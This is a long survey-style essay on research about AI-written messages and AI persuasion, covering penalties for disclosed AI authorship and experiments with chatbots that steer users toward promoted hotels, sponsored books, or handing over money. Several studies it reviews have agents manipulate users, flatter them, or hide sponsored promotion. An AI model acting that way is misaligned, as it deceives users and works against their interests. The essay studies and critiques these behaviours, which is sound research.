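Alex scored 1.33 lower in the AI condition than in the human condition, a very large penalty (Cohen's d = 1.69). The ten ratings were so closely correlated that the score reflects a general opinion of Alex more than perceived sincerity. But participants also mentioned sincerity in their own words, and one in the AI condition would have found Alex "lazy and insincere". Negative words made up 3.2 per cent of first impressions in the AI condition, compared with 0.8 per cent in the human condition.

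People who were told nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex about as favourably as people who knew that Alex had written it. The difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

The uncertain condition lies in between, and Zhu and Molnar used it to estimate how likely readers thought it was that AI had written the email. If readers average the two possible impressions according to how likely each author is, the implied probability of AI is

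p = (I<sub>uncertain</sub> − I<sub>human</sub>) / (I<sub>AI</sub> − I<sub>human</sub>)

where each I is the average impression in that condition. This gives (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39), or about 0.2. So even after a reminder that a chatbot might have written the whole email, readers treated this as roughly a one-in-five chance. They may have thought it likelier than that and given Alex the benefit of the doubt, which the formula can't detect.

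The penalty appeared in both personal and professional scenarios. The implied probability of AI varied little, from 14 per cent for the data analyst's cover letter to 24 per cent for the nanny's application, with the friend's thanks at 18 per cent and the colleague's feedback at 20. But each combination of setting and relationship had only one email, so the experiment is a poor test of whether AI does more damage in personal messages than in professional ones.

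### The second experiment

Zhu and Molnar released the first experiment as a preprint in January 2025. The published paper adds a second experiment with 654 people, which brings the total to 1,301. They ran the second experiment seven months after the first to see whether readers had become more suspicious as AI became more familiar. According to Dolan, the new messages were a dating profile, a social media post about a summer internship and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner.

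Readers had not become more suspicious. Those who knew AI had written the message again judged the sender harshly, and those with no information again responded as if a person had written it. This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's true feelings. All three estimates were lower among readers who knew AI had written the message. Readers with no information assumed as much mental effort as readers who knew a person had written it.

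The AI condition in these experiments is extreme because the sender writes none of the message and edits nothing. The penalty for lighter help may be much smaller, as it was for work email in Sahebi and colleagues' study. It is also unclear how trusting people are outside an experiment. The scenarios presented each message as coming from Alex, and some participants may have accepted that Alex wrote it as part of the story. Someone who gets an unusually eloquent apology from a friend who normally texts in fragments might well suspect that the friend didn't write it.

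### Effort as evidence of care

Zhu and Molnar explain the penalty with signalling theory, which began in economics. A long, thoughtful letter is good evidence of gratitude because writing one takes effort that an indifferent friend would probably not make. With AI, the same letter takes almost no effort, so it has the same weakness as the manager's congratulations.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could make. Let p be the reader's belief, before the letter arrives, that the friend cares. Let a be the chance that a caring friend would send such a letter, and b the chance that an indifferent one would. After reading the letter, the belief should be

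P(cares | letter) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that p is 0.5, and that without AI a caring friend writes the letter with probability 0.6 and an indifferent one with probability 0.1. The letter then raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.86. If AI raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, the same letter raises the belief only to 0.57. (These numbers are invented.)

When p is 0.5, the formula reduces to a / (a + b), which has the same form as the score that Khadpe and colleagues calculated from ratings of warm and cold senders. In their first study, an apology from John scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with a label disclosing AI help, so the label removed all the apology's value as evidence of his warmth. The score for an accusation moved from 0.39 to 0.50, though that change could be due to chance. In the second study, the label lowered John's warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7 for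 an apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks. The labelled apology still made John seem warmer than an unlabelled boast did (4.08).

The formula also implies that the penalty should be small between people who know each other well. If p starts at 0.95, the invented letter raises it to 0.99 if written without AI and to 0.96 if written with AI. An old friend has many other ways to show affection, so one AI letter shouldn't change much. Participants who read about Alex or John had only a few lines of background, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm to established friendships.

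But people expect more of close friends, and some readers hold the use of AI against the sender, as some did with the manager's email. One of Zhu and Molnar's participants would have been "very upset and hurt" that Alex had not taken the time to say thanks personally. That can be reasonable too, because a few sentences of thanks take only minutes to write, and a friend who leaves them to AI may be showing how little it matters to them. Neither team compared an AI thank-you with no thank-you at all, so their studies can't show whether it is weak evidence of care or evidence against it.

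The two teams also give different pictures of how readers explain the use of AI. In University of Michigan's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2026), a news release about the research, the penalty suggests that readers tend to blame the person, for example for laziness, when they could have blamed a lack of time. But when Khadpe and colleagues asked 139 people why John had used AI, the answers were mostly charitable:

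| Reason | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Help finding the right words | 73 |
| A sensitive topic | 30 |
| Saving time | 22 |
| Laziness | 11 |
| Disregard for the reader | 9 |

The labels probably account for much of this difference. John had used AI for "parts of this message", which suggests someone struggling to say the right thing, while Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged. Ratings of John's competence still fell from 4.70 to 4.09 with the label, perhaps because many readers concluded, even if charitably, that he couldn't find the words himself.

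Zhu and Molnar's second experiment supports the signalling account more directly. The penalty disappeared when their analysis controlled for the estimates of mental effort and accuracy. But the same people rated the sender and estimated the effort, so someone who already disliked Alex may have given low ratings for both. A stronger test would vary effort separately, for example by telling some readers that Alex had spent an hour revising the chatbot's draft.

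The account also helps explain which uses of AI people accept. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages in close relationships. The paper itself is about schools, where a message to parents also represents the school. People don't read a meeting reminder for signs of affection, so using AI to write it does little harm. A cover letter is formal too, but employers read it for signs of skill and effort, which may be why AI also hurt Alex's job application.

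### Why AI users are not more suspicious

Molnar reported in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious of AI use in other people's messages than people who never used it. Molnar had expected people who use AI for their own messages to be more suspicious. Frequent users did penalise the sender slightly less when they knew that AI had written the message.

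The smaller penalty is easy to explain. According to research cited in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people who know AI well tend to see its use as pragmatic, while less knowledgeable readers may take it as a sign of incompetence or laziness. The lack of suspicion is harder to explain, and Zhu and Molnar's experiments don't establish its cause.

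The most likely explanation is that readers don't think about whether AI wrote the email. The no-information and uncertain groups knew equally little about who had written it, but the uncertain group, which had just read that it might be AI, rated Alex 0.30 lower. If the no-information group had considered that possibility on their own, their ratings should have been lower too. Using chatbots to write their own emails apparently doesn't make people think of chatbots when they read someone else's.

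Using AI also gives people little practice in spotting it. Senders almost never reveal afterwards that a chatbot wrote a message, so readers don't find out when they have guessed wrong. Other research cited in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts* found that even people who know a lot about language models often can't tell AI text from human text. University teachers, by contrast, now have to detect AI in students' work as part of their job, and Molnar told Dolan that their vigilance can turn into "full-on paranoia". Molnar now plans to test whether high stakes or a bad personal experience with AI messages makes people more suspicious.

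People may assume the best partly out of politeness, since wrongly accusing a friend of using AI for a thank-you letter is worse than being a little naive. This could explain why the uncertain group was so lenient, but not why a reminder alone changed the ratings.

People may also not want to believe that their friends use AI this way. In the first experiment, 46 per cent of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, they guessed that 42 per cent of Americans had ever done so, but only 34 per cent of their friends, relatives and close colleagues. Zhu and Molnar conclude that people underestimate how common the practice is. They may be right, but people who take online surveys probably use AI more than the average American, so their guess for the whole country may not have been too low.

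Believing that AI use is common is also not enough to make people suspect that a particular message was written by AI. Participants in the research that Setionago describes thought other people were likely to use AI, but someone who believes this can still take a friend's apology at face value.

People who admit that AI wrote their apology are penalised, while those who hide it get the credit for a heartfelt one. Admitting only to minor use may not help much. In experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Yet Setionago reports that when people compared open and secret use, they viewed open use more favourably. They seem to value the honesty in principle, but someone reading a single disclosed message has no secret user to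 compare the sender with.

If readers become suspicious, written messages may lose some of their value for everyone, including people who write their own. Molnar notes in the full article, republished by Katie Couric Media, that employers already give less weight to cover letters and rely more on personal recommendations. Molnar suggests a phone call, a voicemail or an in-person conversation for a message that has to seem heartfelt.

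### A note from the florist

If effort is what matters, having another person write the message should do similar damage. *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) tested this with 120 people, who read about Anna, a woman in hospital either after having her first child or with a terminal illness. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a short note that began, "Dear Anna, I'm sending you a warm thought during this time."

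Participants rated the note from 1 to 5 for authenticity, respect and creativity. They rated it again after learning that Roberta had written it herself, used ChatGPT or asked the florist, a stranger, to write it. The table shows the average ratings before and after.

| Author | Authenticity | Respect | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.78 → 2.08 | 4.42 → 3.40 | 2.55 → 2.30 |
| Florist | 3.80 → 2.15 | 4.35 → 3.60 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
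| Roberta | 3.83 → 4.35 | 4.42 → 4.22 | 2.50 → 2.98 |

Authenticity ratings fell by 1.70 points when ChatGPT wrote the message and by 1.65 when the florist did, and the two drops did not differ clearly. The florist could feel sorry for Anna, so a lack of human feeling in the author can't fully explain the drops. Readers seem to have cared whether Roberta had come up with the words herself. Creativity ratings, which people can base mostly on the text, did not clearly fall in either case.

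According to the abstract, ChatGPT caused the steepest declines in authenticity and respect. The averages are lowest for ChatGPT, but 40 people per author is too few to show that AI is worse than a florist. The evidence on whether the effect depends on the occasion is even weaker, since only 20 people saw each combination of author and scenario.

The procedure may have exaggerated the drops. Participants rated the same note again right after being told who wrote it, which suggests to them that the author ought to matter, as Dorigoni and Giardino acknowledge. Participants were also judging a note to someone else, and Anna, who knows Roberta, might be happy just to get the flowers.

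A follow-up with 40 people shouldn't count as a replication until two problems are resolved. Its average authenticity ratings, 3.78 for the friend and 2.08 for AI, and their standard deviations are identical to the first study's figures from before and after people learned about ChatGPT. The paper also describes two incompatible designs, one in which every participant compared all four sources and one in which each participant saw only one. These problems may be reporting errors.

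### Trusting a stranger with money

AI help did little or no harm when the message was a request for trust from a stranger. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 1,637 people in the United States, using a standard experiment called the trust game. Player A starts with 10 points and can send any number of them to player B. The points sent are tripled, and B decides how many to return. If A sends all 10, B has 30 and could return 15, which leaves both players better off, but B could also keep everything. Each point was worth 10 cents, so the number A sent measures how much real money, up to one dollar, A was willing to risk on B.

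Before A decided, B wrote a message to win A's trust. Half of the writers had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested text whenever they paused. They could accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

In the first study, the points readers sent and their stated trust did not differ clearly between those who knew that B had the assistant, those who knew that B did not, and those who knew only that B might have used AI. In the second study, 493 readers each saw eight messages. They sent slightly more points for messages that people wrote alone than for messages from people who had the assistant, but their stated trust was about the same. Telling readers about the AI made no clear difference to points or trust.

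The efficiency in the title is the amount of trust gained per minute of writing, which can rise even when trust falls. For example, a message that takes three minutes to write and gains 6 points of trust scores 2 points a minute, while one that takes two minutes and gains 5.8 points scores 2.9. AI had this kind of advantage in the second study, where it saved time and the messages worked nearly as well. That may suit someone who writes dozens of routine requests, but a person who owes one friend an apology has little reason to care about trust per minute.

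The messages written with AI also scored lower for authenticity, but the scores came from LIWC, a program that counts words in categories that earlier research has linked to traits such as honesty. Nobody asked readers whether the messages seemed authentic, so this result isn't comparable with Dorigoni and Giardino's. LIWC also scored the AI-assisted messages as warmer in tone, and they were longer, with more long words.

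The way readers learned about the AI is a more promising explanation for the different outcome than the choice of measure. Purcell and colleagues tracked money while the other experiments asked for impressions, but their readers also rated player B's competence, benevolence and integrity, and AI made no meaningful difference to those ratings either. Readers in the game learned that B could use an assistant, which is much milder than learning that a friend had sent a chatbot's text unchanged. Heavier use may have hurt B even here, since messages with a larger share of AI text tended to win fewer points. That evidence is weak, because most writers used either almost no AI text or almost all AI text.

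The task probably matters too. Purcell and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on reasons to think someone reliable, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond, and their game concerns the first. Player A wants to know whether B will send money back. B's promise to do so is weak evidence even without AI, because a cheat can type "I'll split it evenly" as quickly as an honest player, so AI could do little to reduce its value. AI can take more away from a thank-you letter or an apology, because part of the value of such a message lies in the trouble someone took to write it.

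A version of the game could test this explanation. Player B would first keep all the money, then send a message, written with or without AI, apologising and asking for another chance. If effort is what makes an apology convincing, readers who know that AI wrote it should send fewer points.

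## A hotel recommendation agent rated for ethical persuasion

A traveller may wonder who profits from a booking agent's advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people talk to three agents that tried to get money from them. They tested whether a short lesson on how companies train language models would make people harder to persuade, and measured how ethical the participants found the persuasion.

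### A lesson and three agents

The 274 participants were adults in the United States. About half watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The rest spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, a tutorial in which they played the role of a language model being trained. They chose likely next words, copied the style of example answers, and picked whichever of two replies a scoring system ranked higher. Several exercises covered persuasion, including how a model can tailor its arguments to a user.

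Each participant then talked to one agent, built on an older OpenAI model (the paper names GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4.1 in another):

- The donation agent tried to raise money for the charity Save the Children.
- The payment agent had no cause at all. Its prompt told it to manipulate the person into handing over money as soon as possible.
- The hotel agent helped the person book three nights in Midtown Manhattan on a budget of $200 a night, while steering them towards promoted hotels.

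The table shows the percentage of people who gave the first two agents any money, and the percentage who chose a hotel that the third had promoted.

| Agent | After the video | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | 75.9 | 69.2 |
| Payment | 32.4 | 26.2 |
| Hotel | 60.0 | 44.7 |
| All three | 59.4 | 48.2 |

After adjusting for differences between the scenarios, the lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 66 per cent. None of the three differences is statistically clear on its own, including the 15-point gap for hotels. All the money was imaginary, so the choices are weaker evidence about behaviour than real purchases would be.

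The lesson also made people a little less likely to give to charity, so it may have made them warier in general. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave the charity more on average ($72 against $63) and the manipulative agent less ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative agent anything.

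It is unclear how the lesson worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who gave in. Unlike the video, the lesson was interactive, so some of the effect may come from having to pay attention.

### How the hotel agent sold its rooms

In each round the hotel agent recommended one promoted hotel and listed four others for comparison. The screen labelled the promoted hotel "Featured" and put it first or second. Fan and colleagues prompted the agent to encourage the user to pay extra if that hotel was over budget. They also gave many of the promoted hotels very few available rooms, so that the agent could mention scarcity. GPT-4o classified 15 per cent of the hotel agent's sentences as mentioning scarcity, compared with almost none of the donation agent's.

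The experiment can't show how many bookings the sales pitch caused, because nobody chose from the same list without it. The agent's success rate was 60 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected if people chose at random from five hotels, but the promoted hotels had advantages besides the pitch. Among the ten hotels that the paper lists as examples, the five promoted ones had slightly better guest ratings (4.62 against 4.54 on average), though they cost about $7 more a night. Most participants explained their choice by practical matters such as price and location.

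### The five TARES questions

Afterwards, participants rated the agent with a version of the TARES test, which Sherry Baker and David Martinson proposed in 2001 for advertising and public relations professionals. The letters stand for truthfulness, authenticity, respect, equity and social responsibility. Fan and colleagues turned each principle into one question, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the hotel agent's average ratings.

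| Principle | What the question asked | After the video | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Did you have enough information for an informed decision? | 5.31 | 6.17 |
| Authenticity | Were the agent and its information sincere and genuine? | 5.00 | 5.60 |
| Respect | Did you feel respected? | 5.22 | 5.74 |
| Equity | Did the agent clearly present important information, including downsides? | 4.78 | 5.23 |
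| Social responsibility | What is your attitude to AI persuasion in general? | 4.07 | 5.11 |
| Average | | 4.88 | 5.57 |

The differences in truthfulness (p = 0.005), social responsibility (p = 0.008) and the average (p = 0.02) are statistically significant, but the others could be due to chance.

The two clear differences come from the questions that fit their labels worst. The first question doesn't measure truthfulness, because people can feel well informed by a false sales pitch, and the last isn't about the hotel agent. Only the authenticity question measures perceived sincerity. No question measured perceived pressure directly, but participants did rate how far they had relied on their own judgment rather than the agent's influence. The lesson made no clear difference to that rating either (5.11 and 5.53).

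Fan and colleagues class the hotel scenario as ethical persuasion. That is debatable, since the agent's instructions put promoted hotels ahead of the user's budget. Participants never saw those instructions and might have given lower ratings if they had.

### Why people resisted more and objected less

The simplest explanation is that people who had taken the lesson spent longer with the hotel agent, 9.5 minutes compared with 7.0 for the others. People who compare hotels for longer will probably feel better informed, which is what the truthfulness question measured, and may also be more likely to find a hotel they prefer to the promoted one. This would explain both results even if the lesson didn't change how honest the agent seemed.

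The lesson may also have changed people's expectations. After exercises on manipulation, a "Featured" label and a remark about the last few rooms could seem mild. People who had taken the lesson rated the hotel agent as more persuasive (5.23 against 4.44), so perhaps they noticed the selling and didn't mind it, which is consistent with the persuasion knowledge model.

Across the three scenarios, people who rated the agent higher for truthfulness, authenticity and respect were more likely to have been persuaded, so resisting it probably didn't improve anyone's opinion of it.

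The improvement could also be due to chance. The lesson did not clearly change the average rating of the other two agents, and the donation agent's average fell slightly, from 5.69 to 5.47. With five questions about each of three agents, a couple of differences this large are more likely to occur by chance than the individual p-values suggest. The truthfulness ratings also varied much more after the video than after the lesson, so very low ratings from a few of the 45 people who watched the video may have pulled its average down.

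### Manipulative replies next to plain ones

A hotel customer usually sees one sales pitch and has nothing to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed each of 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot replies to compare. One reply in each pair was plain, and the other contained a *dark pattern*, a manipulative tactic that steers people towards something they might not otherwise choose. The interviewer first asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without saying that one was meant to be.

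Participants were good at spotting advertising. In one pair, a user asks what colour of light is best for falling asleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of night lights with prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed this, and 29 objected when a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed a padded answer to a simple coding question, and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

Participants often mistook flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. When a chatbot put the user's intelligence in the top 1 or 2 per cent, one participant with little knowledge of AI said they "would immediately assume that the AI is right". In another pair of replies, the user says they have stopped taking medication, and the chatbot says how proud it is. One participant called this "heart-warming", then felt deceived after considering the more cautious reply. They might never have reconsidered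 in an ordinary chat, where there is no other reply to compare.

Recognising a tactic didn't always put people off. In 57 of 310 cases, participants who saw the manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply. Some enjoyed a compliment they didn't believe. Only one of the 31 who noticed the advertising preferred the reply that contained it. (The paper's overall counts of who noticed what don't quite agree, so the 310 is approximate.)

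Participants blamed the company more often when the tactic looked deliberate. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For a reply with invented academic references, which looks more like a malfunction, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six participants thought users were responsible for falling for the flattery. One felt that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

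The participants were mostly students and recent graduates under 30, many of them in computing, so other people might notice less. The advertising was also unusually easy to spot, because the user had asked about light and got a list of products. The hotel agent's users had asked for a hotel, and a promoted answer is much harder to tell from a helpful one when the user is asking what to buy.

### Asking for emotion or reason

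*Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2024) found that tone also affects people's opinions of ordinary recommendations. The researchers had a language model write descriptions of invented films, hotels and household products, then converted them into six tones. Participants compared the versions in pairs. Tone affected almost everything they rated, including persuasiveness, and mattered more for hotels than for films or products.

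Asking a model for a different tone can also change its arguments. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had 12 models, all now old, try to change someone's mind on subjects such as the death penalty and climate change. They told the models to use emotional arguments in one prompt and rational arguments in another. Four researchers then checked 517 of the replies for six well-known influence techniques.

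With the rational prompt, the models mostly appealed to experts and to what other people think or do. With the emotional prompt, they appealed even more often to what other people do, and relied more on sympathy, scarcity and the reader's existing commitments. A hotel company that asked for a more emotional pitch might therefore get new reasons to book as well as warmer wording, and someone would have to check whether those reasons were true.

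Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues also counted words with LIWC. The emotional prompt produced more emotional words, but also more words that LIWC associates with thinking, such as words for insight and certainty. The researchers conclude that emotional prompts can lead to more complex reasoning. This is doubtful, because a sentence like "Think how you would feel" may add to the count without containing an argument. The rational prompt produced more angry words than the emotional one. No readers rated the texts, so the study can't show which kind is more persuasive or seems more sincere.

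In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), readers did have to make decisions. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also got one of three explanations:

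- A neutral explanation.
- An explanation in "a persuasive style".
- An explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One of these described a manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

The predictions were the same in every condition, but people followed them more often with the neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The persuasive style came close to a clear effect. The propaganda had no clear effect on how often people followed the predictions, though it slowed them down. As in the experiment on the flood budget, the plainest wording worked at least as well as more elaborate wording.

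The extra reliance didn't improve accuracy, which stayed about the same in all four conditions, apparently because the explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. Even a neutral explanation had this effect, so a company can't prevent it just by avoiding a pushy tone.

### Why text length is a confounder

A persuasive version of a message is often longer than a neutral one, so length is a *confounder*, something that changes along with the tone and could produce the effect by itself. Suppose one agent writes, "The hotel is $212 a night," and a friendlier one writes, "The hotel is $212 a night, it's two minutes from the theatres, and you deserve a treat." If the second gets more bookings, the reason could be its friendliness or the extra fact about the theatres. Readers may also assume a longer answer took more thought.

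Length seems to help models persuade. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), software that scores persuasive language rated GPT-4's text as more persuasive when the model wasn't asked to match the length of the original. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) tested film recommendations on 759 people. Explanations that referred to more of the films a person had watched increased their intention to watch the new one, but too much detail could feel redundant.

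Marusich and colleagues found similar average word counts for their three kinds of explanation, but individual examples could differ a lot. For one student in the paper, the neutral explanation is about 190 words long and the persuasive one about 120. This may be because the persuasive prompt asked for a "brief" explanation and the neutral one didn't.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) points out that adjusting for length in the analysis can remove part of what an experiment is meant to test. Some of its explanations described a benefit of the greener option or mentioned what other people choose, and doing either takes words. Length didn't appear to matter in this case. Two kinds of explanation, averaging 29 and 34 words, both left choices at chance, and differences in length didn't predict which option people picked.

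A better solution is to write a short and a long version in each tone, with the same facts in all four. The long versions would have to repeat or elaborate on those facts, which might annoy readers, but the experiment could measure that too.

### Language models as judges

Testing so many versions on a language model would be faster and cheaper than testing them on people, but the model may not respond as people do. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57 per cent on the payment agent's task when a model played the person with the money, but only 32 per cent of the people who had watched the video paid. This comparison is loose because the agents and instructions weren't identical.

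*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 LLM judges with 216 people. A model wrote explanations for film recommendations using 18 different prompts. Some prompts withheld both the viewer's history and the recommender's reason, so the model could only invent a plausible explanation. Both groups rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." The table shows the average ratings for the five kinds of explanation that people saw.

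| What the writing model knew | Goal or reader in the prompt | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the viewer's films nor the real reason | Non-expert reader, transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The viewer's films | Non-expert reader, transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The viewer's films | Non-expert reader | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The viewer's films | None | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The real reason | None | 3.12 | 2.61 |

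People rated the invented explanations highest and the ones based on the recommender's real reason lowest. The model judges also put the real reason last. Explanations based on the real reason were at a disadvantage because they were usually a single sentence, and both people and models tended to rate longer texts higher (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51). Participants were also judging recommendations meant for someone else, and they might have noticed an invented taste in films more easily if it had been attributed to them.

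Of the six statements, people agreed most that the explanation would help them tell when a recommendation was wrong. The LLM judges were more sceptical of this. People's answers to this statement correlated closely with their other ratings, so they may have been expressing a general liking for the explanation.

The averages make the judges look better than they are. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the human ratings best, but its alpha was only 0.45. People hardly agreed with one another (0.04 to 0.11), so there was no single human opinion for a model to reproduce. The models' ratings varied less than people's, so a panel of models would underestimate how differently real customers react. When the researchers allowed some randomness in the output and repeated the ratings, eight of the 14 judges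 gave identical answers less than half the time.

LLM judges can still help narrow down a long list of kinds of explanation. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using large models for this, after testing whether a model interprets each question as people do. A company could use such a model to reduce 18 kinds to five, then ask customers about those. Someone would also have to check the explanations against the recommender's own records, since neither the people nor the models reliably detected made-up reasons.

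## A chatbot that promotes sponsored books

The hotel agent's promoted rooms had slightly better guest ratings than the others, so it is hard to say how many bookings came from the sales pitch. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) avoided this problem by picking a fifth of the books at random and calling them sponsored. No company had paid for the promotion, and the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. If people clearly favoured them, it must be because of how the shop presented them.

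### Five versions of a bookshop

The 2,012 participants were Americans who read eBooks on at least one or two days a week. The catalogue had 5,495 Kindle titles from two lists of popular books on the website Goodreads. Participants looked for a book and chose one to receive free after the study, using one of five versions of the shop:

- Search: each page listed ten results, with two sponsored books at the top and nothing to show that they were sponsored.
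- Neutral chat: a chatbot showed five books at a time. The sponsored one came first, but every book had its ordinary catalogue description.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and tried to talk the participant into choosing the sponsored book, without disclosing the sponsorship.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot did the same, but a warning told participants beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those had a "Sponsored" label.
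- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot promoted the sponsored books while trying to keep participants from noticing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. The first three versions of the shop ran in January 2026 and the last two in February. Comparing labelled or concealed persuasion with plain persuasion therefore means comparing two separate groups of people, though both were recruited in the same way.

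### What people chose

The three main measures were whether participants chose a sponsored book, whether they kept the book when they could have $1 instead, and how accurately they detected the promotion. Participants choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Detection accuracy |
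|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4 | 33.1 | 2.9 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8 | 30.3 | 3.6 |
| Persuasion | 61.2 | 37.6 | 17.9 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5 | 38.7 | 35.1 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7 | 38.2 | 9.5 |

Putting sponsored books at the top of the search results had no clear effect, and replacing search with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference either. Persuasion added 34.4 percentage points to the rate with neutral chat. With neutral chat, about 73 per cent of people chose an unsponsored book, so persuasion won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have done so. (This assumes that the sales pitch put nobody off a sponsored book they would have chosen anyway.)

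Concealment lowered the chatbot's rate by about 20 percentage points, but the rate was still about 14 points higher than with neutral chat. No two models differed clearly within any version of the shop. With plain persuasion, the rates ranged from 47.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 67.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, with about 80 people per model.

### How the detection score works

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books that the chatbot or search page had seemed to favour. Their score was the percentage of those books that were sponsored, and everyone else scored zero. If two people in a group of ten noticed bias and scored 100 and 60 per cent, the other eight would score zero and the group's average would be 16 per cent.

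A low average can therefore mean either that few people noticed anything or that those who did marked the wrong books. The next table shows these two cases separately.

| Version | Noticed bias (%) | Accuracy of those who noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 24.4 |
| Neutral chat | 10.7 | 37.6 |
| Persuasion | 22.3 | 80.1 |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9 | 87.3 |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6 | 68.0 |

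Most people who used the persuasive chatbots noticed no bias, but those who did could usually point to the right books. With search, accuracy was close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Missing a sponsored book doesn't lower the score, so someone who saw four and marked only one of them would still score 100 per cent.

The score measures what participants knew, not how honest they thought the chatbot was. Someone who spotted every sales pitch would score 100 per cent even if they considered the pitches normal for a shop, and a participant could distrust the chatbot from the first message and still score zero because they couldn't say which book it favoured. The survey didn't ask whether the chatbot seemed sincere or pushy. The nearest item was "I felt in control of the shopping process", which the paper reports only as part of a satisfaction average.

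The 35.1 per cent for labelled persuasion is especially easy to misread. Salvi and colleagues say that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books despite the labels, but the survey asked about bias. Someone who had read every label could reasonably answer that they noticed no bias, because they didn't consider an openly labelled promotion biased. The researchers similarly suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Asking people whether they remembered the labels would have helped to settle this.

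### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

Suppose a reader asks for a gentle village mystery. In this invented example, a persuasive chatbot might describe the sponsored book as "an absolute gem, and perfect for you, since you love a slow-burning plot," and a rival as "a village mystery, though the pacing won't suit everyone." The favouritism shows when the two are compared, but a reader who saw only one would have little reason to suspect it.

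To measure such differences, Salvi and colleagues listed 11 tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models checked all 1,207 conversations with a persuasive chatbot for these tactics, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. In a check on 75 descriptions, the results agreed closely with those of two researchers (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88).

With plain persuasion, strong praise was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books, and appeals to a book's popularity were 33 points more common. The next table shows how some of the other differences shrank when the chatbot concealed its aim. A plus sign means the feature was more common for sponsored books, and a minus sign means it was less common.

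| Feature of the description | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Links the book to the reader's tastes | +65 points | +33 points |
| Adds caveats or warnings | −55 points | −38 points |
| Is flat and minimal | −42 points | −8 points |
| Length | +67 words | +29 words |

Labelling sponsored books hardly changed the chatbot's behaviour. It still described them in 64 more words than rival books, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

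The chatbot also made claims about books' reception that the catalogue neither supported nor contradicted, such as that critics see a book as a landmark. These claims were 43 points more common for sponsored books, while claims that the catalogue showed to be false were only 3 points more common. A check for false claims would therefore miss most of the unsupported praise.

In the neutral chat, the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books were similar in style. They would have been similar whatever the model did, because they came from the catalogue and the sponsored books were chosen at random. Salvi and colleagues see the similarity as evidence that models treat products evenly when they have no persuasive aim, but the experiment doesn't show how even-handed a model is when it writes its own descriptions with no sponsor. Even without a sponsor, the brands a model recommends can depend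 on how shoppers describe themselves.

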